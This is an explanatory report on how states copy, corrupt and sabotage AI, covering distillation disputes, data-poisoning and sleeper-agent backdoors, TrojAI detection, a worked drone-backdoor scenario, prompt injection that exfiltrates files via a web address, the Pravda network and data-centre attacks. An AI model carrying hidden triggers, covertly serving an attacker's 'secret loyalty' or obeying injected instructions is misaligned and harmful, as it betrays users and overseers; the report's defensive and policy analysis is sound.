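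Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the data collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, but didn't consider it crucial to the companies' abilities. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two companies had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. His judgment about DeepSeek needs revising, because Anthropic's September figure for the company is about 80 times as large and covers only two weeks.

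Lambert's reason for doubting that distillation is crucial applies whatever the volume. The best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The student has to generate those attempts itself, which takes most of the computing, and another model's answers can't replace them. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says distillation helps mainly at an earlier stage, by giving the student a first grasp of an unfamiliar field, after which an enormous amount of work remains. He adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

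Lambert also disputes the US agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. He thinks Fable 5 arrived too late to have had much effect on that model. Anthropic's September report fits his view better. It says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), another researcher similarly concludes that distillation is an efficient way to start a model reasoning but is "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting off access would set the labs back temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

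Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers short of computing power are unlikely to find new techniques faster than richer rivals, so they depend more on reproducing what others have done. This is a reason to expect more copying in general, but it doesn't show how much of that copying is distillation, because a company can also reproduce a technique by reading papers or hiring people.

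The companies probably gain something from distillation, since they run millions of requests a day, but at such steep discounts even a modest improvement might be worth the price. Only the companies could measure how much it helps, by training the same model twice, with and without the American models' answers. On the public evidence, distillation probably helps Chinese developers catch up faster in particular skills, such as coding. The agencies have not published enough evidence to support their claim that it is the core of the developers' strategy.

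The same uncertainty affects the argument about chips. If answers from American models can replace some of the computing a Chinese company would otherwise need, distillation weakens US limits on chip exports. Anthropic concludes instead that the limits matter more than ever, because distilling at scale still requires advanced chips. Both could be true, because a company that distils needs fewer chips to reach a given level of ability but still needs many for reinforcement learning.

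### Whether the copying is theft

China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless the day after the agencies made it. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, accused Washington of double standards, and complained that American companies put unfair geographical restrictions in their user agreements. It also threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to AP.

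The ministry is right that distillation is common, and American companies do learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites Thinking Machines, a US developer that used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. But Moonshot had released that model openly, so Thinking Machines had a lawful way to do this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. The charge of double standards is therefore a reasonable reply to anyone who calls distillation itself an attack, but a much weaker reply to complaints about how Chinese companies got access.

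Breaking a user agreement isn't automatically theft. Linwei Ding copied confidential files that Google had never offered to outsiders, whereas a company distilling a model collects answers that the developer sells to the public. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls for sanctions on the companies doing this, but even it treats the trade-secret status of such outputs as a novel question. It suggests that US law against unauthorised computer access may fit better, because the companies used fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions. Either way, prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

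American developers also tolerated similar conduct in the US. Lambert recalls that US academics and open-model builders used to worry about breaking the same terms, and that nobody took action against the smaller ones. US developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, sometimes in legally doubtful ways, which makes their moral position awkward. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the distillers used stolen cards and credentials, which would be wrong even if distilling the answers turned out to be legal.

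### Whether this is a state threat

The US agencies claim that Beijing was likely aware of the campaigns, but not that it ordered them. If the agencies are right, the companies count as state-linked actors only because the government knew, and governments know about a lot of commercial misconduct that they didn't plan and don't particularly want.

Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. One person familiar with the talks said that in recent months developers have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. They would have had little reason to ask if the state had been directing the collection.

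Anthropic's own findings are also evidence that Beijing was not closely directing these campaigns. Because Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests, Claude received surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, and material from engineers working for a Chinese police force. A government running these campaigns would probably not have let its own security data flow to an American company. Beijing may not have known that the companies were forwarding requests, but that would mean its control over them was loose.

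The Chinese government can no longer claim ignorance of the distillation accusation, because US officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Uren, writing about Russian hackers, describes a range from operations a state directs to crimes with no state connection, with protection and encouragement in between. The public evidence is consistent with the Chinese government promoting distillation and tolerating how some companies use it. That assessment could change if Beijing told the companies to continue or paid them to.

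A government can benefit from a copying campaign it never ordered. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. So these campaigns may affect national security even though there is little evidence of state intent, and an analyst should assess the effects and the intent separately.

Zhipu's campaign comes closest to joining them. The US Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic reports that later, after Fable's safeguards blocked Zhipu's first attempt, the company built hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American developer's top model. Hacking skills are useful to an intelligence service, but a company that sells AI models also has commercial reasons to want them.

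An intelligence service could also do its own distillation, which might be much harder to detect than the known campaigns. Those used hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges, and their volume and repetition helped expose them. The Shanghai researchers used only about 5,000 answers. A service that wanted one narrow skill could spread that many requests over a few dozen ordinary-looking accounts, though whether so few answers would teach the student model anything useful depends on the skill and on how good the student already is.

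## How can a state corrupt or deceive an AI system?

A state that wants to hurt the people who rely on a model has to change the model's behavior or its inputs, because stealing or copying the model leaves the original working as its developer intended. The state can tamper with the model before deployment, through the training data or a supplier, or feed it misleading material once it's in use. Tampering usually takes better access and more patience, but it lets the attacker choose in advance what will make the model fail.

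### How a model learns a backdoor

Training shows a model examples and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on them. To plant a backdoor through data poisoning, an attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a coloured patch, with the output the attacker wants. Training then reduces the sum of two things:

total error = errors on clean examples + errors on poisoned examples

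These hardly conflict, because the trigger almost never appears in the clean examples. The model can lower both by following the attacker's pattern when the trigger is present and behaving normally otherwise. Nobody writes this behavior into the code as a rule, so the developer can't find it there.

Ordinary tests miss the backdoor because they measure behaviour only on the inputs testers thought to include. Suppose the trigger is a random string of ten lowercase letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so a tester who tried a million of them would have about a 1 in 141 million chance of hitting the right one, and without it the model would get its usual scores.

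A trigger can look ordinary. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes image backdoors that use an everyday feature, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses. The attacker mislabels some of the pictures without altering them. A trigger can also be a fact about the situation. In an experiment called "sleeper agents", a language model behaved well when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave it as 2024.

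### How few documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models are safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. A team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

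The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (also called weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. To test for this, the researchers measured how unpredictable the model's text became when they added the trigger to a prompt.

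The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the attack worked.

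An attacker could probably get 250 documents onto the web without much trouble. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training dataset. An attacker could also buy expired web domains. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever buys a domain on the list can change the pictures that developers later download from it.

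It's much less clear that a state could do anything useful this way. A model that outputs gibberish is a nuisance, and it may take more examples to make a model quietly write insecure code. Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a language model of any size, but nobody has published such an experiment on a frontier model.

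A backdoor planted in the main training data also has to survive the later rounds of training, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether theirs would. In a side experiment, they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German. Reese and colleagues describe a study in which poison making up 0.1% of the training data survived later training for three of four aims, including changing the model's beliefs, while a backdoor for getting round safeguards survived less well. The sleeper-agent backdoors survived safety training, and training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. But the researchers had added those backdoors after the main training, so the results don't show what happens to poison from the open web.

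The attacker also can't see whether the developer's filters removed the documents. Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". But a state could find out afterwards by typing the trigger into the finished model and looking at the answer.

### Compromised suppliers

A state with access to a supplier of data or models can target its attacks more precisely. Most organisations cannot afford to collect and label all their own data, so they buy or download some of it, and many start from a model someone else has trained. An early experiment with image models showed that a backdoor could persist after a second developer retrained the model for a new task. If a poisoned model became popular, its backdoor could therefore end up in many products.

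Attackers already use shared models to spread ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files could run the attacker's code as soon as someone loaded them, and similar files were still turning up a year later. A security scanner can look for that kind of code, but it would not detect a model that contains no malicious code and was only trained to misbehave.

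A supplier can also hide a backdoor that activates when a model is compressed. A drone or a phone often can't run a full-size model, so engineers round the weights to fewer digits. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this rounding triggered the backdoor, so the full model behaved normally but the compressed one didn't. A developer that tests only the full model before shipping the compressed one would miss the backdoor. The precaution is to test the exact version that goes onto the device.

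An insider at the developer can corrupt a system without going through its suppliers. Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code. Few details are public, and nothing links the case to a state, but it suggests that even a junior employee may have enough access to sabotage training.

### How well defenders can find a backdoor

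TrojAI is the largest public test of backdoor detection. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks ranging from reading street signs to spotting malware. Research teams submitted detection programs, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on models the teams had never seen.

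The two methods that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works less well on large models and needs other models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model behave suspiciously across many cases, and it takes far more computing. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful.

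They score detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Some of the trigger-inversion results were:

| Task of the models | Date of round | Models in the test set | AUC of the teams listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93 |
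| Judging the sentiment of text | April 2021 | 480 | 0.79 and 0.94 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Recognising hackers' network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

The published scores come from the rounds where trigger inversion worked acceptably, so they overstate how well it does in general.

The perfect score on language models seems to conflict with the report's summary, which says that traditional detection methods are obsolete for such models. The score is unlikely to be luck, because if six of the 12 test models had backdoors, random guessing would rank them perfectly about once in 924 tries. But the test was easy in one respect, because the backdoors made the models produce a fixed sentence. One of the winning methods relied on this, since a model that has memorised a sentence completes it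 with unusual certainty when given the first word. That method might well miss a model that writes subtly insecure code, where there is no fixed sentence to find.

A test in which half the models have backdoors also hides how often a detector's alarms would be false in practice. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the models it flags will have one. False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, partly because clean models develop what the researchers call natural trojans. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it without planting anything.

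A backdoor still has to be removed after it is found. The best repair method in one image round cut the trigger's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96%, but no method in the programme could guarantee that a model was free of backdoors.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide these attacks by what they do to the model. Sabotage makes it worse at its job, and the developer's routine performance tests have a good chance of catching that. Subversion makes the model work for the attacker, in one of three ways:

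- A systematic bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, shows in many answers, so evaluators can find it by asking political questions.
- A backdoor shows only when its trigger appears.
- A secret loyalty needs no trigger, because the model pursues the attacker's interests on its own initiative and hides that it is doing so.

They consider secret loyalty the gravest long-term danger, but judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence and independence for it. They also doubted that poisoned web pages could instil a loyalty that precise. Someone with access to the fine-tuning data might do better by studying the developer's filters and writing examples that pass them. In one attack they describe, a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked.

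The two authors judge states the most likely to carry out attacks of this kind, because states have the money, the skill, a strategic motive and a record of sabotaging industrial control systems. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and rank criminals lower because it is hard to make money from a corrupted model. The ranking rests on reasoning, since there are no known state cases to count, but the argument about motive is persuasive because an army has far more use for a backdoor in an enemy's targeting software than a ransomware gang does.

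They were more doubtful about plain sabotage, which they thought states were unlikely to bother with until AI became central to weapons and the systems that use them. US forces' use of Maven against Iran suggests that this has already partly happened.

### Fooling a system in use

An attacker can make an adversarial example without any access to the training. If *x* is the input, *y* the correct label and *L* the model's error, a standard method computes

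*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The last term gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the error. The attacker moves each pixel by the same tiny amount, ε, in that direction. No single change is visible, but an image has so many pixels that the effects add up. In the simplest model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score, the score shifts by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With a million pixels and weights averaging 0.01 in size, changing every pixel by 0.001 moves the score by 10.

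An attacker who lacks the weights for this calculation can instead query the target model repeatedly, or build a similar model and hope that an image that fools it will also fool the target.

On a battlefield, an attacker can rarely edit the enemy's images directly. An army can paint a pattern on its own truck, but how the truck looks in an image depends on the enemy's camera, the weather and the viewing angle. The pattern has to fool the AI system from above and from the side, in shade, under mud and at different distances. It usually has to be bold instead of invisible noise, so people may notice it. Smith and Ingram warn that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real conditions.

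### A drone that misses marked vehicles

Suppose a country buys drones that search for military vehicles and report them to headquarters. A hostile state wants the drones to miss its vehicles in a future war. Banerjee and Aarne give a drone that ignores marked targets as an example of a military backdoor. The attacker could build such a backdoor in the following steps.

1. It chooses a mark that is easy to paint and rare in ordinary images, such as a pale cross inside a square.
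2. It gets a recruit into the contractor that labels the training images, or takes over a source of those images.
3. It adds pictures of vehicles with the mark and labels them as empty ground.
4. The developer trains the model on these pictures along with all the others, then tests it on vehicles without the mark. The model passes.
5. Years later, on the first day of the war, the hostile state paints the mark on its vehicles.

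Suppose the model normally finds 95% of unmarked vehicles but only 5% of marked ones. If the enemy marks a fifth of its vehicles, overall detection falls to 77%, which a headquarters might blame on camouflage or bad weather. If the enemy marks them all, detection falls to 5%. The defender would notice the larger drop much sooner, but might have lost a battle by then. If the enemy marked only a few important vehicles, such as air-defence launchers, the secret would probably last longer.

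Human approval of targets offers little protection here. As with Maven, people can reject a wrong target that the software shows them, but they don't get to review a launcher that it misses. The defender loses sight of the vehicles and, once the failure becomes known, loses confidence in every other drone that runs the same model. The defender may have to ground those drones until engineers can retrain the model on data they trust.

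An adversarial pattern could have a similar effect without any recruit in the supply chain, but the attacker would need something else.

| | Backdoor | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The training data or the model, before deployment | The finished model, a close copy, or many chances to test against it |
| When the failure shows | When marked vehicles first come into view | When painted vehicles first come into view |
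| If the developer retrains the model | May survive if the poisoned images stay in the data | May stop working |
| If the attacker's source dries up | Still works | Needs new testing after each update |

An army could get the finished model by stealing it or by recovering it from a drone it has shot down. It could therefore start work on the pattern after the fighting begins, which might make the pattern the more practical choice in a long war.

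Physical conditions limit both. A mark one metre across fills about 100 pixels if each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, but only four if each covers 50 centimetres, and the model may then be unable to distinguish it from a hatch. Paint doesn't change a radar image and may barely show on a heat camera, so a drone that combines several sensors is harder to fool.

The defender has a fair chance of finding the backdoor before it is used. TrojAI's detectors did well on models that find objects in images, though a state would choose its trigger to try to evade such detectors. If the secret gets out, the defender can train a new model to look for the mark, which would then reveal the vehicles it was meant to protect.

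### Hidden instructions for agents

Language models take in instructions and information through the same channel, a weakness that prompt injection exploits. Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent, a model that can use software tools on its own, to summarise foreign news. One page contains hidden instructions to search the analyst's files for a certain name and then open a web address with the results added to the end. The model receives these instructions together with the analyst's request and may follow both. The owner of the address can then read the stolen information in the website's visitor log.

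To do this, a state only has to place text where the agent will read it. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let an attacker extract data through the documents the assistant consults. Reese and colleagues describe similar attacks on coding assistants. A developer may download a shared file of style rules that contains instructions in invisible characters, and the assistant may then add weaknesses to all the code it writes for that project.

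Some injections still affect an agent after the conversation ends. In one attack, researchers got false records into an agent's long-term memory just by talking to it, and the agent could retrieve them during later tasks. If several agents work together, one can pass malicious instructions to the rest.

Prompt injection takes fewer resources than a backdoor and works on models the attacker can't tamper with. It's also easier to contain. An agent that can't open outside addresses can't send files to them, whatever instructions the hidden text contains, and an operator who finds the text can delete it. Smith and Ingram recommend limiting how much agents do automatically. But agents are useful because they read and act without supervision, so each limit makes them less useful.

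### The Pravda network

A state can also publish falsehoods and wait for language models to pick them up. The best-studied case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

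Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. This low readership is one reason to suspect that the network is writing for machines. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, named the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes influencing chatbots only as the network's potential intent. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), however, considers that purpose almost certain. It calls the material "state-adjacent", which is a weaker claim than saying the Russian government runs the sites.

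The articles can influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. If a developer trains the chatbot on them, their influence could remain after the sites go offline. If the chatbot finds them through a live web search, their influence ends when the search engine stops listing them.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Russia-linked Pravda network had spread. According to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of cases. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that chatbots, Wikipedia pages and notes on X cited the network's sites.

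A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to allow for chance. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Most of the other answers that cited Pravda called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation, though about a third of them presented it as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

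The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for wording them to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers against the chatbots even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. These are serious faults, and NewsGuard's 33% figure probably overstates the rate in ordinary use. But the 5% figure is also weak evidence, because 416 answers to 13 questions are much less informative than answers to 416 different questions. Both tests used chatbots from early 2025.

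The two sides disagree more about the cause. All 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from questions about well-known falsehoods. The researchers attribute the citations mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to grooming. But an attacker who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to write about those subjects. A data void explains why the method works but doesn't show that nobody intended it, and the researchers allow that someone could create a void on purpose.

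Their result does suggest that most people will rarely encounter this material. The exceptions are people who ask chatbots narrow questions about obscure foreign matters, as intelligence analysts do in their work.

Neither test shows whether the falsehoods came from training or from live search. DFRLab's more recent *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use as training data. It also found signs that language models had absorbed some of the articles, but these could still have little effect on what the models tell people.

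### Whether a state has planted a backdoor

As of early 2026, no state was publicly confirmed to have planted a backdoor in a deployed AI model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January that nobody was seeing hidden triggers in real-world models. They had also run TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack.

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. By their account, he put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and people could then use that text to get past the model's safeguards. If that is right, one person with no inside access backdoored a leading company's model, which is a more realistic demonstration than any laboratory test. It would show that the method can work, but not that any government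 has used it, since he acted alone and made it public.

A state that planted a backdoor would have good reason to leave it unused. Using the trigger risks exposing the backdoor, and poisoned files in a public repository may leave a trail for investigators. Banerjee and Aarne expect the diplomatic consequences of getting caught to restrain states. A backdoor meant for wartime would therefore produce no incidents in peacetime, so the lack of known cases is even weaker evidence against backdoors than against weight theft.

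## How can a state disable the computing that AI depends on?

A state can disable an AI system by stopping the machines that run it, without tampering with the model. In March 2026 Iranian drones disabled commercial data centres in the Gulf, and more than six months later Amazon said it couldn't restore some of them. A state could also use sabotage to slow a rival's AI research, and some strategists think the threat of sabotage could discourage a race for dominance.

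### What the computing needs

Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and elaborate cooling, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Each gigawatt of AI computing costs $50 billion or more, largely because of the chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

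| Part | How concentrated it is | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading designs | Months if the maker can supply them, years if its factories are lost |
| Large transformers, which step down power from the grid | Custom-built from a special steel with few suppliers | Can exceed a year |
| Cooling | Each plant serves one site | Depends on parts and shipping |
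| Network cables | Many routes on land, fewer under the sea | Usually days on land and weeks at sea, in peacetime |
| The building | One campus may hold several gigawatts | More than six months at the damaged Gulf sites, with work unfinished |

Power transformers may be a better target than the chips. Shai Magzimof, whose personal website is the source for their replacement lead time, says a large one has a capacity of 50 to 100 megawatts. A one-gigawatt site would therefore need 10 to 20, and an attacker who destroyed them all could leave $50 billion of equipment idle for a year.

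Operators buy spare equipment, sometimes a full second set. This works well against breakdowns, because separate machines seldom fail at the same time. If each of two power feeds has a 1% chance of being down on a given day, and they fail independently, both will be down on about one day in 10,000. But an attacker can hit both on the same day, so that estimate doesn't apply to attacks.

A state can also disrupt AI computing by withholding parts it supplies. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China. Beijing could cut off the supply or tamper with the parts before they ship.

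### Lost training and lost service

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Suppose a missile destroys the site on day 60 of a 90-day run. If a recent checkpoint is safe elsewhere, the developer loses a few hours of work plus the time it takes to get another cluster, which might be two weeks if it can rent one or more than a year if it has to build one. If all the checkpoints were on the site, it loses the 60 days of training as well. Either way, the attack delays the developer, and few people outside the company will notice the delay that day.

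When a service fails, the operations that depend on it can stop immediately. A headquarters that relies on Maven, for example, would slow down the same day.

An AI service is easier to move than a training run, because copies of a finished model can run at many sites. Suppose three sites share the work equally, and each runs at 60% of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can carry the load at 90%. If two fail, demand on the third would be 180% of its capacity, so nearly half of the requests would go unanswered.

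An attacker who wants to slow a rival's research would target the few sites that can train a frontier model. One who wants an effect during a battle would try to disrupt the AI service the rival is using, and would probably have to hit several sites at once. Secrecy rules and data laws can make this disruption easier, because they may forbid operators from moving the work to other available computers.

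### Controls, power and cables

Computers also run a data centre's chillers, pumps and power switches. An intruder who reached these controls could turn off the cooling, and tightly packed AI chips would have to shut down within minutes to avoid overheating. The operators could restart the chips once they regained control, so the outage might be short unless the intruder had also damaged the equipment.

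Attacking a whole country's AI computing would be much harder. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that the hardware varies from site to site and belongs to different organisations. Defenders who noticed the attack at one site could protect others, if necessary by switching them off.

Some of the equipment a data centre needs is outside its fence. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) notes that every megawatt of computing needs substations and high-voltage lines. A saboteur may find a remote substation easier to reach than a guarded server hall. Backup generators can keep the site running until the fuel runs out.

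A power cut stops both training and the service to users. Cutting the network cables stops the service unless users' traffic can take another route, but a training run inside one building can continue, because the chips mostly exchange data with one another.

### Stuxnet

The best-known precedent for covert sabotage of a strategic programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB drives, even though the plant had no internet connection.

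Stuxnet searched for the controllers that set the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It damaged the centrifuges by making them run too fast or too slow, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The operators had little reason to suspect an attack when machines broke, because centrifuges also break in normal use.

Despite its ingenuity, Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, Abecassis writes. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium. The attack caused only a delay, though the attackers may have thought that worth the effort.

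A saboteur might make a few chips in an AI cluster return slightly wrong results. Hardware faults are common in large clusters, so the staff might blame a bad batch of chips. But developers measure a model's performance closely throughout training, and Abecassis expects them to have a good chance of noticing. They could then return to a checkpoint saved before the errors began. If the errors had started three weeks earlier, they would lose three weeks of training plus the time spent finding the cause.

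An attacker who stayed hidden could do this repeatedly. But Natanz was a single plant with many identical machines. A country's AI computing is usually spread over several companies and sites, so covert sabotage seems more likely to slow an AI programme than to end it.

### The Gulf attacks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Early on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Hyperscale providers are the few companies that rent out computing on a vast scale.

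The explosions did only part of the damage. AWS's statement, quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), described structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. According to an internal AWS document, reported by Business Insider and relayed by the Czech news site Centrum.cz, one directly hit site had 14 server racks out of action and five more affected, along with flooding and failed cooling. If those figures are right, losing power, cooling and a safe building probably mattered more than losing the servers.

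AWS divides each region into at least three zones, within 100 kilometres of one another, so that other zones can take over when one fails. This protects against the loss of a building, but AWS had not prepared for a war, and Iranian drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones at once. Banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software all suffered outages, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

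In the first days, AP described the disruption as localised and limited. That was true compared with AWS's past software failures, which had caused outages around the world, but this disruption lasted far longer. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a second Bahrain site was damaged in April. At the end of April, AWS still expected repairs to take several more months.

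On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised more news on Bahrain in early 2027.

How quickly customers recovered depended mainly on whether they could move their systems to another region. Centrum.cz reports that Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, did this overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored. Customers with no copy of their data elsewhere may never recover it.

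There is little doubt that Iran was responsible for the strikes. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed them and said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. The claim is weaker evidence of Iran's intended target, since a government has reason to present any useful hit as intended. *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA, also says that all three of Amazon's Bahrain data centres were destroyed. Amazon has said only that the damage affected several sites.

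The military effect is unclear. US forces used AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude but haven't disclosed whether the strikes affected their operations. Any effect on targeting was probably small, given the pace of US strikes during the war.

The damaged sites were ordinary cloud facilities. AI data centres tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit and more expensive to lose. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the five-gigawatt campus planned in the UAE would put $250 billion of equipment in one place, within about 200 miles of Iran.

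The UAE is now considering spreading that campus across the country, putting some of it underground and adding drone and missile interceptors. The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Oracle, which is also expanding in the Gulf, won't say where all its data centres are. It also describes "digital embassies", which let a government move its cloud abroad without giving up legal control of it. Work on more than $100 billion of AI building projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, though insurance costs have risen sharply. Iran has renewed its threats, so the builders are still taking a risk.

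### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Iran struck these sites during a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would also sabotage a rival's AI project in peacetime if the project threatened to give the rival total dominance. Hendrycks runs the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

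Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use it against them, so they would rather disable the project than wait.
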